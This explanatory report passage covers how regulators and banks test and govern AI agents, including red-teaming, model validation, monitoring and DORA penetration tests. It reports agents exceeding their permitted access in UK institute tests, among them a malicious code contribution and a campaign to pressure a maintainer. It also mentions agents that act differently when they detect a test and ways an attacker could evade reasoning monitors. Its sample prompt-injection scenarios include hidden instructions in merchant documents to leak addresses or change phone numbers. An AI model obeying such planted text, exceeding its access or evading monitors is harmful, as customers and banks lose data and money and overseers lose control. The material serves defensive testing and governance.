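In the meantime, MAS and a group of companies published a white paper in July proposing safeguards that operate while an agent is working. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry-developed framework. Such safeguards could block a bad payment that no test had anticipated, but a bank would still need to test the safeguards.

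The most detailed advice on testing agents comes from another Singaporean body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary and applies to companies in any industry. It advises them to check whether an agent completes its task, follows policy and calls its tools correctly, and to test the whole workflow, not just the final output. It also recommends testing agents individually and together, repeating the tests under varied conditions, releasing agents gradually and continuing to monitor them. This is close to what examining a trajectory requires, but the framework does not call for an independent tester. It may change soon, since CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is reviewing its frameworks to account for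 more autonomous systems.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, proposed 12 "sound practices" for AI in financial institutions. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists their subjects, including board oversight, materiality, model selection, performance management, human oversight and cyber risk. None of the practices is devoted to adversarial testing. XBRL International's *FSB consults on responsible AI adoption in finance* (2026) notes that the FSB's report also discusses the particular challenges of agentic AI, and the FSB (2026) asked respondents whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI.

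The final report, published on 16 October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*), is not binding. In its analysis of the June version, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden wrote that the FSB was not creating new international standards but was likely to influence supervisors. The list may therefore be useful to a bank with branches in several countries, whose local examiners could all end up working from something similar.

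### Voluntary standards

Companies often cite two other documents when they describe their AI controls. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, organises the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Its companion profile for generative AI suggests red-teaming among many other actions, and in February 2026 NIST started a separate initiative on standards for agents. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the management system a company uses to govern its AI. An outside body can certify a company against it, but the certificate concerns the company's processes, so a certified company can still run an agent that nobody has red-teamed.

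Both documents are voluntary unless something else, usually a contract, makes them binding. If a bank's contract with a software vendor requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification and a yearly red-team report, a vendor that fails to supply them breaches the contract. Government purchasing terms can have the same effect.

Laws can also reward voluntary testing. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, a company accused of a violation has a defence if it found the violation itself through adversarial testing or red-teaming. The defence also applies if the company found the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. It protects both deployers and developers, but will matter to few banks because the Act's prohibitions are narrow and mostly concern intentional misuse.

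### The regimes compared

The table leaves out NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, whose force depends on the contract or law that refers to them.

| Regime and status, December 2026 | Whom it binds | Names adversarial testing? | Requires an independent tester? | Covers agents? | Trigger for a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (applies now), with voluntary Code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Yes | Not in the Act; the Code asks for outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Through the model, tested with tools | Under the Code, material changes and six-monthly reports |
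| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Mainly providers, with lighter duties for deployers | No, but testing is compulsory | No, for most listed uses | If the agent's purpose is high-risk | Substantial modification |
| UK, SS1/23 (in effect) | Banks with approved internal capital models | No | Yes, though in-house staff qualify | Probably, under a broad definition of "model" | Regular revalidation; material changes |
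| Canada, E-23 (from May 2027) | Federally regulated financial institutions | No | Yes, though in-house staff qualify | AI models yes; autonomy affects the risk rating | Schedule set by risk rating; significant changes |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines (from October 2027 and October 2028) | All financial institutions | Not among the main expectations | In proportion to risk | Yes, expressly | In proportion to risk |
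| Singapore, agentic AI framework (voluntary) | Nobody | Recommends tests of whole workflows and robustness | No | Yes, its whole subject | Continued monitoring and testing |
| California, SB 53 (in effect) | Large developers | No | No, but they must disclose outside evaluators' role | Only for catastrophic risk | New or substantially modified model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers | No | No | Only for catastrophic risk | New or substantially modified model |
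| FSB sound practices (final, non-binding) | Nobody | Not as a subject of its own | No fixed rule | Discusses them | Performance management over the system's life |

### Developer and deployer duties

The rules in the table only partly fit a simple division in which developers of the largest models must test and companies that deploy agents must only manage their risks. Only the EU explicitly requires developers to carry out adversarial tests. California and New York require them to publish a method and follow it, which is a disclosure duty that includes testing but largely lets the company choose how much to do.

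The description of deployers is more accurate. Supervisors in Britain, Canada and Singapore want a bank to know its AI systems, grade them and check them in proportion to the risk, but none requires it to test an agent by attacking it. In the EU, however, a bank that builds its own high-risk agent will have to run tests from December 2027, and some financial firms must already undergo threat-led penetration testing of their live systems. Independence requirements are stricter for deployers than for developers. A British bank's validators must be separate from the people who built the model, whereas a Californian developer can have its own team test the model as long as it discloses how far outsiders were involved.

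It makes sense to put the explicit duties on developers. If a model can help someone build a weapon, the developer can find that out once for thousands of customers, who lack both the access and the expertise to test for it. But most of what could go wrong with the dispute agent depends on the bank's choices. The developer doesn't know that the agent can issue refunds, what the limit is, or that it reads messages from merchants who might want to deceive it. A developer could meet every duty in Article 55 without learning anything about those risks, because they are not systemic risks.

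The rules on repeat testing leave a similar gap. When the developer releases an updated model, the EU's Code may require it to reassess systemic risk, but that reassessment won't show whether the bank's agent still respects its refund limit. When the bank gives the agent a new tool, the developer has no reason to retest, and the bank retests only if its own policy counts a new tool as a material change. The AI Act requires developers to give companies that build on their models documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. But the fuller risk reports under the Code go to the AI Office, so the bank would have to negotiate for the test results it needs most.

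## The case for extending model risk management to agents

Large banks already keep a list of their models, employ people to check them, and have a procedure for stopping one that fails. A new department for AI agents would have to build all this from nothing and then earn the authority to overrule a business line. This is the strongest reason to bring agents into model risk management, even though US supervisors left them out of SR 26-2. *Beyond GenAI governance*, an article by the consultancy Guidehouse, advises banks with mature programmes to extend them to agents and to make red-teaming a condition of deploying an agent.

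Red-teaming would also have more effect as part of model risk management. An outside tester can show that an agent leaks data, but a validation team can keep the agent out of use until someone fixes the leak. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat independent red-teaming as the agent version of effective challenge, with the authority to block a release. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.

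The argument assumes that firms already have model risk management in place, which is probably truer of banks than of other financial companies. Aldridge and Krawciw looked at 75 large US money managers that disclose AI use in regulatory filings and found that only 24 reported a formal governance policy.

The card-dispute agent shows what the extension would involve. Suppose each case can take several days because the agent has to wait for the merchant's reply. The agent can refund up to $500 without approval and must pass larger refunds to staff.

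### The inventory entry

The inventory entry for a credit score describes a formula. The entry for an agent has to describe a whole deployment, not just the rented model. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, identify a deployment by its model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner, and by the time at which that configuration was in force. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, and the work comes from MLCommons, a non-profit. For the dispute agent, an entry along these lines might look like this:

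| Element | What the bank records |
|---|---|
| Model | Developer, exact version and settings, and whether the developer can change the model without notice |
| Instructions | The full standing text, with a version number and a hash (a short code that changes if anyone edits the text) |
| Tools | Transaction search, complaint search, case notes, merchant messages, refunds |
| Permissions | Records of the complaining customer only; messages to the merchant in the disputed transaction only; refunds up to $500 per case |
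| Memory | What the agent carries from one day to the next, where the bank stores it, who can edit it and when it expires |
| Dependencies | Other models and agents whose output it uses, such as a fraud score |
| Owner and limits | A named manager in card operations, and the uses the bank has ruled out |

A credit score has no equivalent of the dispute agent's memory. The agent may summarise a merchant's letter on Monday and work from that summary on Thursday without reopening the letter. If the summary is wrong, or includes an instruction the merchant hid in the letter, the error will affect every later step. A validator therefore needs to see the stored notes as well as the messages.

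### Materiality

Guidehouse would grade agents by the actions they can take, the systems they can reach and whether the bank can reverse what they do. Narayanan and Nagaraj turn similar factors into a score:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). Each tool adds 0.5 points if it only reads internal data, 1 if it only reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones, up to a total of 20. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, the riskiest, and those that score below 15.2 are in Tier 3.

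A bank might give the dispute agent 6 for impact and 4 for autonomy, since staff see only the exceptions. Its two search tools add 1 point in total, case notes add 2.5, and messages and refunds add 5 each, for a total of 13.5. The score is 0.6 × (6 × 4) + 0.4 × 13.5 = 19.8, which puts the agent in Tier 2. If a person approved every action, autonomy would drop to 1 and the score to 9.0, which would put the agent in Tier 3.

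The formula has three weaknesses. Impact measures the worst harm from a single incorrect output, so an agent that settles ten cases a day scores the same as one that settles ten thousand. A large number of tools can also raise an agent's tier by itself, although Narayanan and Nagaraj write that they have proved it never can. Their claim holds for agents with little impact or autonomy, but the dispute agent scores 14.4 before counting any tools, just below Tier 2. A long list of harmless read-only tools could add 8 points and move it into Tier 2. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the weights for a simulation, and nobody has checked them against actual losses.

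### The design review

Before running the agent, validators examine whether its design could work safely. They would first check where the $500 limit is enforced. If it appears only in the agent's instructions, a cleverly worded letter might lead the model to exceed it, but a payment system that rejects larger refunds would block them whatever the letter said. The validators would also check what the limit applies to, because a cap on each refund would let the agent settle a $1,200 dispute with three payments of $400. Hsu and colleagues' catalogue of 55 controls includes caps on the value, volume and speed of transactions.

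Merchant messages need a different control. A bank can often recover a mistaken refund, but it can't recall a customer's file after sending it to a stranger. Nagaraj and Lee recommend removing capabilities that could cause harm nobody can undo. The messaging tool could fill in a fixed form with the transaction's date, amount and reference number, and have no way to attach a file.

Guidehouse would be stricter about refunds as well. It lists executing payments among the actions that need explicit human confirmation, however confident the agent is. The bank's automatic refunds break that rule, so the card department would have to justify the exception, perhaps by showing that the sums are small and that it usually recovers mistaken refunds.

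### Testing whole trajectories

Validators can test a credit-scoring model by feeding it old applications. To test the dispute agent, they need a copy of the bank's systems with invented customers, a merchant mailbox they control, and a clock they can move forward so that a five-day case takes minutes.

In one test, a customer disputes a $430 hotel charge. The agent finds the transaction and writes to the hotel. Two simulated days later, the testers reply as the hotel, attaching a booking confirmation that contains a hidden instruction to send the cardholder's home address "for verification". On the fourth day, they send a second, harmless message and let the agent finish. The validators then read the whole trajectory. They check whether the agent waited for the merchant's deadline, what it stored in memory after the first reply, whether it tried to send the address, and whether the ledger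 matches what the agent told the customer. An attempt to send the address counts as a finding even if the messaging tool blocked it, because the next version of the tool might not.

Other failures involve no attacker. Guidehouse says the typical one is a chain of individually acceptable steps that leads to an unintended outcome, as with the three $400 refunds. Hsu and colleagues propose testing an agent on routine cases mixed with ones that are near or beyond its remit or that involve conflicting instructions, outdated data, broken tools or slow handovers to staff. They would repeat the runs and set floors, which are minimum conditions the agent must meet regardless of its average performance. If the dispute agent settled 98% of cases correctly but sent one customer's data to the wrong merchant, it would fail. Passing a few hundred runs would still be little evidence that an agent is free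 of a failure that happens once in fifty thousand.

In simulations, Nagaraj and Lee tested a fixed set of safeguards against attacks that were much stronger in one respect, such as a higher rate of attacks or access to more accounts. They also tested an attack that was moderately stronger in every respect at once, and it exceeded every harm limit, by 1.5 to 2.3 times. This suggests that a red team for the dispute agent should test a ring of customers and friendly merchants who file hundreds of plausible $480 claims, as well as look for a single spectacular exploit. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers in the simulation, so the result is a reason to try such a test but not evidence of how real attackers behave.

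### Monitoring and revalidation

Once the agent is live, the bank can track how often staff reverse its refunds, how often it hands over a case, and how many forbidden actions its tools block. The bank should investigate a cluster of refunds just under $500, since customers could have learned the limit. It also needs complete records. Narayanan and Nagaraj want every run logged in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, with access for the model risk team that doesn't go through the business line.

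The bank should revalidate the agent when it changes the underlying model, adds a tool, widens a permission, alters what the agent remembers or gives it a new kind of case. Raising the refund limit to $1,000 should also prompt revalidation, even if the agent behaves as before, because a successful attack would be worth twice as much.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. Narayanan and Nagaraj would require a new validation after any edit to the instructions, even a spelling correction. Hsu and colleagues sort changes into those that cancel an approval, those that need partial retesting and those that don't matter, but they list the boundary between full and partial retesting as an open research question. A bank could run a fixed set of test cases after every edit and call in the validators if the results change.

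Long cases create a problem that credit scoring doesn't have. If the model changes on Wednesday, a case opened on Monday and still open will start under one version and finish under another, a combination nobody has tested. The bank could let open cases finish on the old version or hand them to staff.

### Validating beliefs, forecasts and actions separately

When the dispute agent refunds the wrong customer, it may have misread the evidence, or read it correctly and then broken the bank's policy. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a way to tell these failures apart, and is the only one of the four technical proposals considered here to test its method on real data.

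Dixon describes an agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of decisions made with incomplete information. The agent can't directly observe the state of the world. It receives clues, assigns a probability to each possible state (its "belief"), makes forecasts from those probabilities and chooses an action. The reward, or "utility", depends on both the action and the true state.

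Suppose the dispute agent gives a 60% probability that a thief made the payment and 40% that the customer did. The merchant then produces a signed delivery note from the customer's address. If such notes turn up in 20% of thefts and 70% of genuine purchases, the probability of theft should fall to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 30%.

A validator can check this step without considering the refund. Of the many cases the agent gave a 30% probability of theft, about 30% should turn out to be thefts. The Brier score measures this by adding up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Here it would be 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if a thief made the payment and 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the customer did. A lower average over many cases is better. The validator can then separately test the agent's forecasts (for example, whether the bank will recover the money),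 its actions given those probabilities, and whether its goal matches the bank's. An agent that aims to close cases quickly might do well by its own measure and still treat customers badly.

The framework also suggests a consistency test. Two otherwise identical disputes should get the same decision if different paperwork leads to the same probabilities, because an ideal decision-maker in a POMDP needs only its current probabilities.

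The agent in Dixon's case study managed a portfolio of seven US stocks, a gold fund and a government bond fund, using market data from June 2024 to June 2026. Each month a language model estimated the probabilities of five economic conditions, including an AI boom, a recession and a crisis. Conventional formulas turned those estimates into forecasts and then into a portfolio. The agent's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for the risk taken, was 1.68, compared with 1.26 for a portfolio that held the same assets in equal amounts. The agent's worst fall from a peak was also smaller, at 7.8% compared with 11.8%, but it earned less, about 16% a year compared with 23%.

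Dixon also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Forecasts from market data alone gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.60. Adding economic data directly to the forecasts reduced it to 1.46, while adding the language model's probabilities raised it to 1.68. Changing the main settings one at a time kept the ratio between 1.58 and 1.75.

The probabilities were much less impressive. The model gave a crisis an average probability of 55%, but only 6 of the 18 months were later classified as crises. It gave an AI boom 7%, but 5 months qualified as one. Someone who checked only the risk-adjusted returns would have missed these errors, which supports Dixon's case for testing each stage.

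The study is too small to establish more than that. It covers only eighteen monthly decisions, and Dixon had to label the months from later market returns because nobody can observe the "true" state of an economy. A bank could label its cases more reliably, since many disputes end with fairly clear evidence of who made the payment. But the portfolio agent was easier to examine piece by piece than most agents, because its language model only supplied probabilities and separate formulas did the rest. In the dispute agent, one language model might weigh the evidence, choose the action and write the letter. The bank could make it record a probability before each refund, but that number might have little to do with why it issued the refund.

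### Credit-risk arithmetic for one agent

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose in a default, and the amount owed at that point. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to an agent:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Severity replaces the share lost, and blast radius (how many accounts, records or systems one action can reach) replaces the amount owed.

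If each step carries a small chance *h* of a harmful action, the probability of at least one in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. Suppose the dispute agent takes 40 steps that matter in each case, with a 0.1% chance of harm at each. The probability is 3.9% per case. For 80 steps it is 7.7%, slightly less than double. (Nagaraj and Lee write that the risk grows faster than the number of steps, but their formula gives the opposite.)

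Severity depends on how much the bank can recover. Suppose a bad refund costs $500, and the bank notices 80% of them in time and gets the money back in half of those. It then recovers 40% on average and loses $300 per bad refund. With one account affected, expected harm is about $12 per case, or nearly $12,000 a day for an agent handling a thousand cases a day. These inputs are invented, and a bank would need to collect its own figure for each.

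Multiplying the averages of the three factors can badly understate the average loss, because an attack can raise the chance of a harmful action, hide the evidence and open up more accounts at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 agent sessions and found an average loss of $1,775, while multiplying the separate averages gave $838. Attacks made up 3% of all sessions but 98% of the worst 1%.

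They also derive a test for when a bank must remove a capability instead of relying on staff to catch its misuse. Suppose leaking a customer file costs the bank at least $50,000 and happens in one case in 10,000. The worst 1% is 100 cases, one of which is the leak, so the average loss in that group is at least $500. If the bank will accept an average of only $300, better detection and recovery can't bring the agent within that limit, and the bank must prevent at least some of the leaks.

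This result depends on the assumption that human review can't intercept the irreversible action. That is reasonable for an agent that sends messages the moment it writes them. It doesn't hold if a staff member approves every attachment first, and in Nagaraj and Lee's earlier simulation, reviewers blocked most of the dangerous actions they examined. All the paper's figures are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating the real values a hard, unsolved problem, partly because harmful actions are rare and attackers keep changing their methods.

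### Inventories that follow connections between agents

The dispute agent might rely on a second agent to extract dates and amounts from merchants' documents, and a third agent might use the dispute agent's decisions to write a weekly fraud report. If the second agent starts misreading dates, the other two will produce errors even if each passed its own tests.

Narayanan and Nagaraj would record these links as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to the ones that use its output. Software would update the graph whenever someone changed an agent's configuration. When an agent failed a test, the system would stop it and every agent downstream of it. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure stopped that agent and the six that depended on it, and left the other ten running. They point out that the stopping rule guarantees this result. It is less clear whether a bank can draw the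 graph correctly in practice when agents choose some of their connections as they work.

Their inventory would also track changes in how an agent reasons. It would convert the agent's written reasoning into lists of numbers, average them over a set of approved runs, and compare that average with recent runs. For a Tier 2 agent such as the dispute agent, they would want at least 200 approved runs, with people reading at least a tenth of them. A moderate shift would prompt a human review, and a large one would suspend the agent.

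In the simulation, the monitor caught all seven agents with altered reasoning and raised no false alarms for the other ten. However, the simulation used artificial numbers instead of real reasoning, and the alterations were large. The more useful finding was that a common way of setting the alarm threshold would have flagged unchanged top-tier agents about 90% of the time, because it ignored the extra noise in a small sample of recent runs. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action, and that an attacker who knew the approved pattern could stay close to it. Nagaraj co-wrote both this proposal and the credit-risk one, so they are not independent support for the same approach.

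### Agent reliability profiles

Hsu and colleagues want banks to describe agents in a common format, the agent reliability profile. In each profile, the bank would claim that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls. A test could disprove this claim. For the dispute agent, the setting might be consumer card disputes in one country. Permitted actions would include reading records, writing to merchants and refunding up to $500, and prohibited actions would include changing its own permissions and creating other agents. The profile would also have an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it.

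A profile can have three levels of evidence. At the first, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At the second, the bank tests the agent, and at the third, a qualified outsider runs the tests. A bank can reach different levels for different parts of the claim, but the overall level is the lowest of them, so thorough tests of the refund tool can't make up for an unchecked claim about human approval.

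The treatment of human approval is the most original part of the proposal. Suppose the bank requires staff to approve every refund. Hsu and colleagues would look at how long staff take, how often they change or reject a refund, and whether they notice wrong proposals that the bank has planted and will stop before any money moves. If staff approve everything within seconds, the profile would classify the agent as more autonomous than the bank claims in its policy.

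The profiles are still a working draft from September 2026, with no results from real banks. The draft lists 52 possible uses, including dispute resolution and chargebacks. One of the first planned tests will check whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words.

### The objection that an agent is not a model

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) quotes SR 26-2's definition of a model, which ends with "quantitative estimates". A $430 refund issued by an agent is an action, not an estimate. Nagaraj and Lee accept this point and conclude that validators should measure the consequences of actions instead of the accuracy of estimates.

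The definition limits what the supervisory guidance covers, but a bank can include anything in its own inventory. Most of the work also applies to agents. Independent reviewers can question a design, test it and refuse approval whether the output is a number or a letter to a merchant. The objection is stronger against the quantitative side of model risk management. Banks hold capital to absorb loan losses, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that no reserve can undo a data leak. A validation team that added the dispute agent to its inventory but tested only how accurately it predicts who will win a dispute would miss most of what could go wrong. Guidehouse warns that mature model risk programmes can create this kind of "false sense of coverage".

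### The objection that vendors update too quickly

Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical trading strategy built on another company's language model. An upgrade to the model changes the strategy's returns without breaking any single part of it or setting off an alert. A yearly validation would come too late.

Narayanan and Nagaraj would check the provider's version number every hour for top-tier agents and every day for Tier 2 agents, and suspend an agent as soon as the number changed. If a new version arrived every six weeks and validation took two weeks, the dispute agent would be out of service a third of the time. It would be better to keep running the old version while validators test the new one, but this works only if the vendor allows it. Checking version numbers also won't reveal a change that the vendor doesn't announce, though running the same test disputes every day might.

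Automation can shorten validation itself, and banks may be tempted to use AI agents for that too. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) cautions that comparing such agents with manual work credits them with improvements that come from digital records and ordinary automated tests. A bank may therefore get much of the speedup from simple scripts, which are easier to check.

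Banks' own staff create a similar problem. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at BNY, a large US bank, are building agents on its internal platform. No validation team could examine each agent in depth, so Hsu and colleagues propose validating the platform's limits once, including the most autonomy and the widest range of actions any agent on it can have, and letting each agent rely on that result. A flaw in the platform would then undermine every approval that relied on that validation.

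The objection holds against validation on a fixed schedule, but validation triggered by changes can still work if vendors announce updates or let customers stay on an old version long enough to test the new one.

### The objection that validators can't attack

Many validators have spent their careers checking default rates and pricing formulas, and may never have hidden an instruction in a document or broken into a system. Nagaraj and Lee require a red team that can find ways around a model's safeguards, but they offer no evidence that validation teams have this skill. None of the other three proposals measures it either.

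A bank can hire specialists, as it already does for unusual financial models, to attack the dispute agent. The bank's validators explain which outcomes would matter, such as split refunds or a missed deadline, and refuse approval until the bank fixes what the specialists find. Validators may also spot failures that a security tester would miss, because three $400 refunds look normal to someone who doesn't know the bank's policy.

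When a red team finds few flaws, a validator who knows little about attacks can't easily tell whether the agent is robust or the team is weak. One partial remedy is to plant a few known flaws in a test copy of the agent and see how many the team finds. Even a skilled team can be misled if the agent behaves differently when it detects a test, so Nagaraj and Lee recommend realistic tests that the agent's developers have not seen.

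## The case for testing agents as an operational and security risk

Some security and risk writers think AI agents need controls like those a bank applies to a new clerk, rather than the validation it applies to a credit score, because what an agent can do with its access matters more than how well it reasons. A bank checks a clerk's background, issues a login that opens only the systems the job needs, sets a spending limit and has a colleague release larger payments. If something looks wrong, the bank suspends the login before investigating. If these writers are right, the security and operational-risk teams, who already control access and handle incidents, should lead the testing of agents.

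### Employees and accounts

Mannix (2026) argues in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust* that the uncertainty in generative AI means risk managers need "a more adversarial approach". Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. If an employee who can open ten thousand customer files connects an agent to their own login, the agent can open them too.

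Trent (2026), in *Don’t Anoint the Agents*, asks whether companies are giving agents authority faster than they are providing "identity, boundaries, and someone who is accountable when it is wrong". Trent is writing about agents that defend computer networks, but the question applies equally to agents that serve customers. Wilson (2026), in *A live operational risk*, complains that AI governance exists on paper but is not enforced. That complaint strengthens the case for relying on security teams, because they can usually revoke an agent's credentials within minutes, whereas a validation team may only be able to withdraw its approval.

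These are opinion pieces, but tests by the UK's AI Security Institute support the point about access. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These included an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to persuade a project's maintainer to approve a contribution. The agents did not have to escape the test environment, because their access was wider than the authority the testers meant to give them. The 8% rate is weak evidence about banks, since these agents were working on a hacking task, but a bank can easily make the same mistake with permissions.

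Supervisors' questions partly fit the view that agents should be tested as an operational and security risk. Tolomia lists kill switches among the subjects that US examiners raise. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Banks Are Embracing AI*, reports that US and European regulators are looking at agents, cyber safeguards and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption.

Agents differ from clerks in ways that affect testing. A clerk who opened a letter saying "ignore your manager and send me this customer's file" would probably report it. An agent might obey, because a language model can mistake text in a document for an instruction from its operator. Five hundred copies of the agent would also share this weakness, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next.

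An agent with access to every customer record can decide to read any of them. A conventional program using the same account reads only the records its code calls for, so its excess access may go unused for years.

### How a red-team exercise runs

Suppose a bank has an agent that answers customers' emails. It can read attachments, change a customer's phone number or address, waive fees of up to $50 and lock a lost card.

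The exercise starts with a threat model, a written account of who might misuse the agent, what they would want and how they could reach it. The most serious threat here is a criminal who wants the bank to send a customer's security codes to another phone. A customer might also try to talk the agent into repeated fee waivers, and an employee might tamper with its standing instructions. The team lists every source of text the agent reads, since an attacker could use any of them. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) notes that systems which accept requests in ordinary language are easier to use but also easier to attack, including through malicious instructions in documents. It concludes that finding such weaknesses requires red-teaming.

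The bank then agrees the scope in writing, including the systems and dates, the actions testers must not take, and the person who can stop the exercise. The legal team has to settle permission for any live test. The scope should restrict the agent as well as the testers, because the agents in the UK tests affected outsiders. For the email agent, the bank could block messages to any address it does not control.

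As in validation, testers can use invented customers in a copy of the bank's systems. They can also put test accounts in the live systems, with phone numbers that belong to the bank and balances nobody can withdraw. Live testing is riskier, but it shows whether monitoring staff notice anything. Afterward, the bank must keep the invented customers out of its fraud statistics and delete whatever the testers planted, including any notes the agent saved to memory.

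Each scenario sets out a starting point, a harmful outcome and the controls that should prevent it. In one, a scanned change-of-address letter also contains an instruction for the agent to replace the customer's phone number. The testers record whether the agent tried to change the number, whether another control blocked it and whether anyone noticed. Other scenarios might involve a customer who requests the same waiver in five separate emails, or an order to suspend the agent while it has forty requests open.

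The team grades each finding by how much harm it could cause, how many customers it could affect, whether the bank could undo the harm and how reliably testers could repeat the attack. A changed phone number would rank near the top even if the attack worked in only one run in five, because it could give a thief control of the account. A wrongly waived $50 fee would rank low unless customers could repeat the trick thousands of times.

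A named person then has to fix the fault. As with the dispute agent's refund limit, a control outside the model is safer than new wording in its instructions. Here the bank could require a code from the old phone before anyone changes the phone number.

Retesting takes more than one clean run. If the attack originally worked 20% of the time and the repair did nothing, ten runs would still all be clean about 11% of the time (0.8^10), assuming the runs are independent. It takes 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Testers should also reword the hidden instruction, in case the repair blocks only the original wording, and include legitimate letters to check that the agent still handles ordinary changes of address.

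### Threat-led penetration testing in the EU

Some large financial firms in the EU already have to run exercises with many of these stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, requires them to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team imitates real attackers and tries to break into the firm's live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure.

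A public authority decides which firms must take part. By default, it must include:

- banks that regulators have identified as systemically important, and members of their groups
- payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years, and electronic money institutions above similar thresholds
- central counterparties and central securities depositories, which stand behind trades in financial markets
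- the largest trading venues and insurers.

The authority can exempt a firm if its importance or technology risk does not justify a test, and it can add other firms. Under Article 26, a selected firm must run a test at least every three years, although its supervisor can ask for tests more or less often. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions.

When the authority notifies the firm, the firm appoints a small control team to manage the test. The control team proposes which functions to include, and both the authority and the firm's management body (usually its board) must approve the scope. The security staff who defend the firm do not know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual.

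An outside threat intelligence provider then studies who might attack the firm and proposes scenarios. The head of the control team picks at least three. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly reports to the control team and the authority's test managers. If testers get stuck, the control team can give them the information or access they need to try the next stage. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens data or important services.

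A firm may use its own staff as testers if the authority approves, but it must bring in external testers for every third test. A team that mixes insiders and outsiders counts as internal. At one test every three years, a firm could go nine years between fully external tests. The biggest banks, known as significant institutions, may use only external red teams, according to *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA. External testers normally need at least five references, insurance against negligence and misconduct, and a manager with at least five years' experience.

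The testers deliver their report to the control team within four weeks of the end of the attack phase. The control team passes it to the defenders and the authority's test managers. The defenders write their own report, and both sides replay the attack together to see what the defenders missed. The firm then sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the problems. The plan must give the root cause of each problem and name the staff or department responsible for fixing it. If a different body supervises the firm, that body also receives the plan. The authority issues an attestation once the process is complete.

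### What agents would need

An agent that supports a critical function, such as payments, could already fall within one of these tests. But the articles of the delegated regulation don't mention AI agents, and a firm could complete an approved test without attacking an agent. The table compares the existing rules with what a test designed for agents would probably need.

| | Threat-led penetration testing | Agent testing |
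|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Mostly large or systemically important firms | Any firm whose agent could cause serious harm |
| When | At least every three years | Before launch and after material changes to the model, tools or permissions |
| Where | Live systems | Mostly a copy, with some live test accounts |
| Scenarios | At least three, built around threats | Attacks, plus ordinary cases with no attacker |
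| Repetition | One successful route can establish a weakness | Many runs, because the agent's behaviour varies |
| Who receives the results | The control team, the defenders and the authorities | The same people where an authority is involved, plus the agent's owner and, for faults in the model, its developer |

The rules on scope and results would work well for testing agents. The card department could not quietly leave out its riskiest agent if the board had to approve the scope. A finding would be harder to ignore if someone outside the firm received the repair plan. A smaller bank whose tests no outside authority oversees could still have its board approve the scope and receive the results.

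This timetable would be too slow for testing agents. A firm has up to six months to submit its scope. Threat research typically takes about four weeks, the attack phase takes at least 12, and the replay can take place up to ten weeks later. Once the authority confirms that both teams' reports are complete, the firm has eight weeks to submit its summary and repair plan. With a 12-week attack phase, a firm that used all the time allowed would take about 60 weeks, not counting the authority's approvals. The developer could replace the model inside the email agent several times before the bank finished. Banks would need a much shorter test for each material change, and could keep the full exercise for an occasional check on the whole organisation.

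Testing agents in live systems does have one advantage. The defenders do not know they are in a test, and the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested than it would in an artificial environment.

### When there is no intruder

The main weakness of the security view is that an agent can cause harm without being attacked. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent may take an unexpected action to reach its assigned goal and create vulnerabilities that are hard to spot in real time. These problems can compound as the agent keeps working in the bank's systems.

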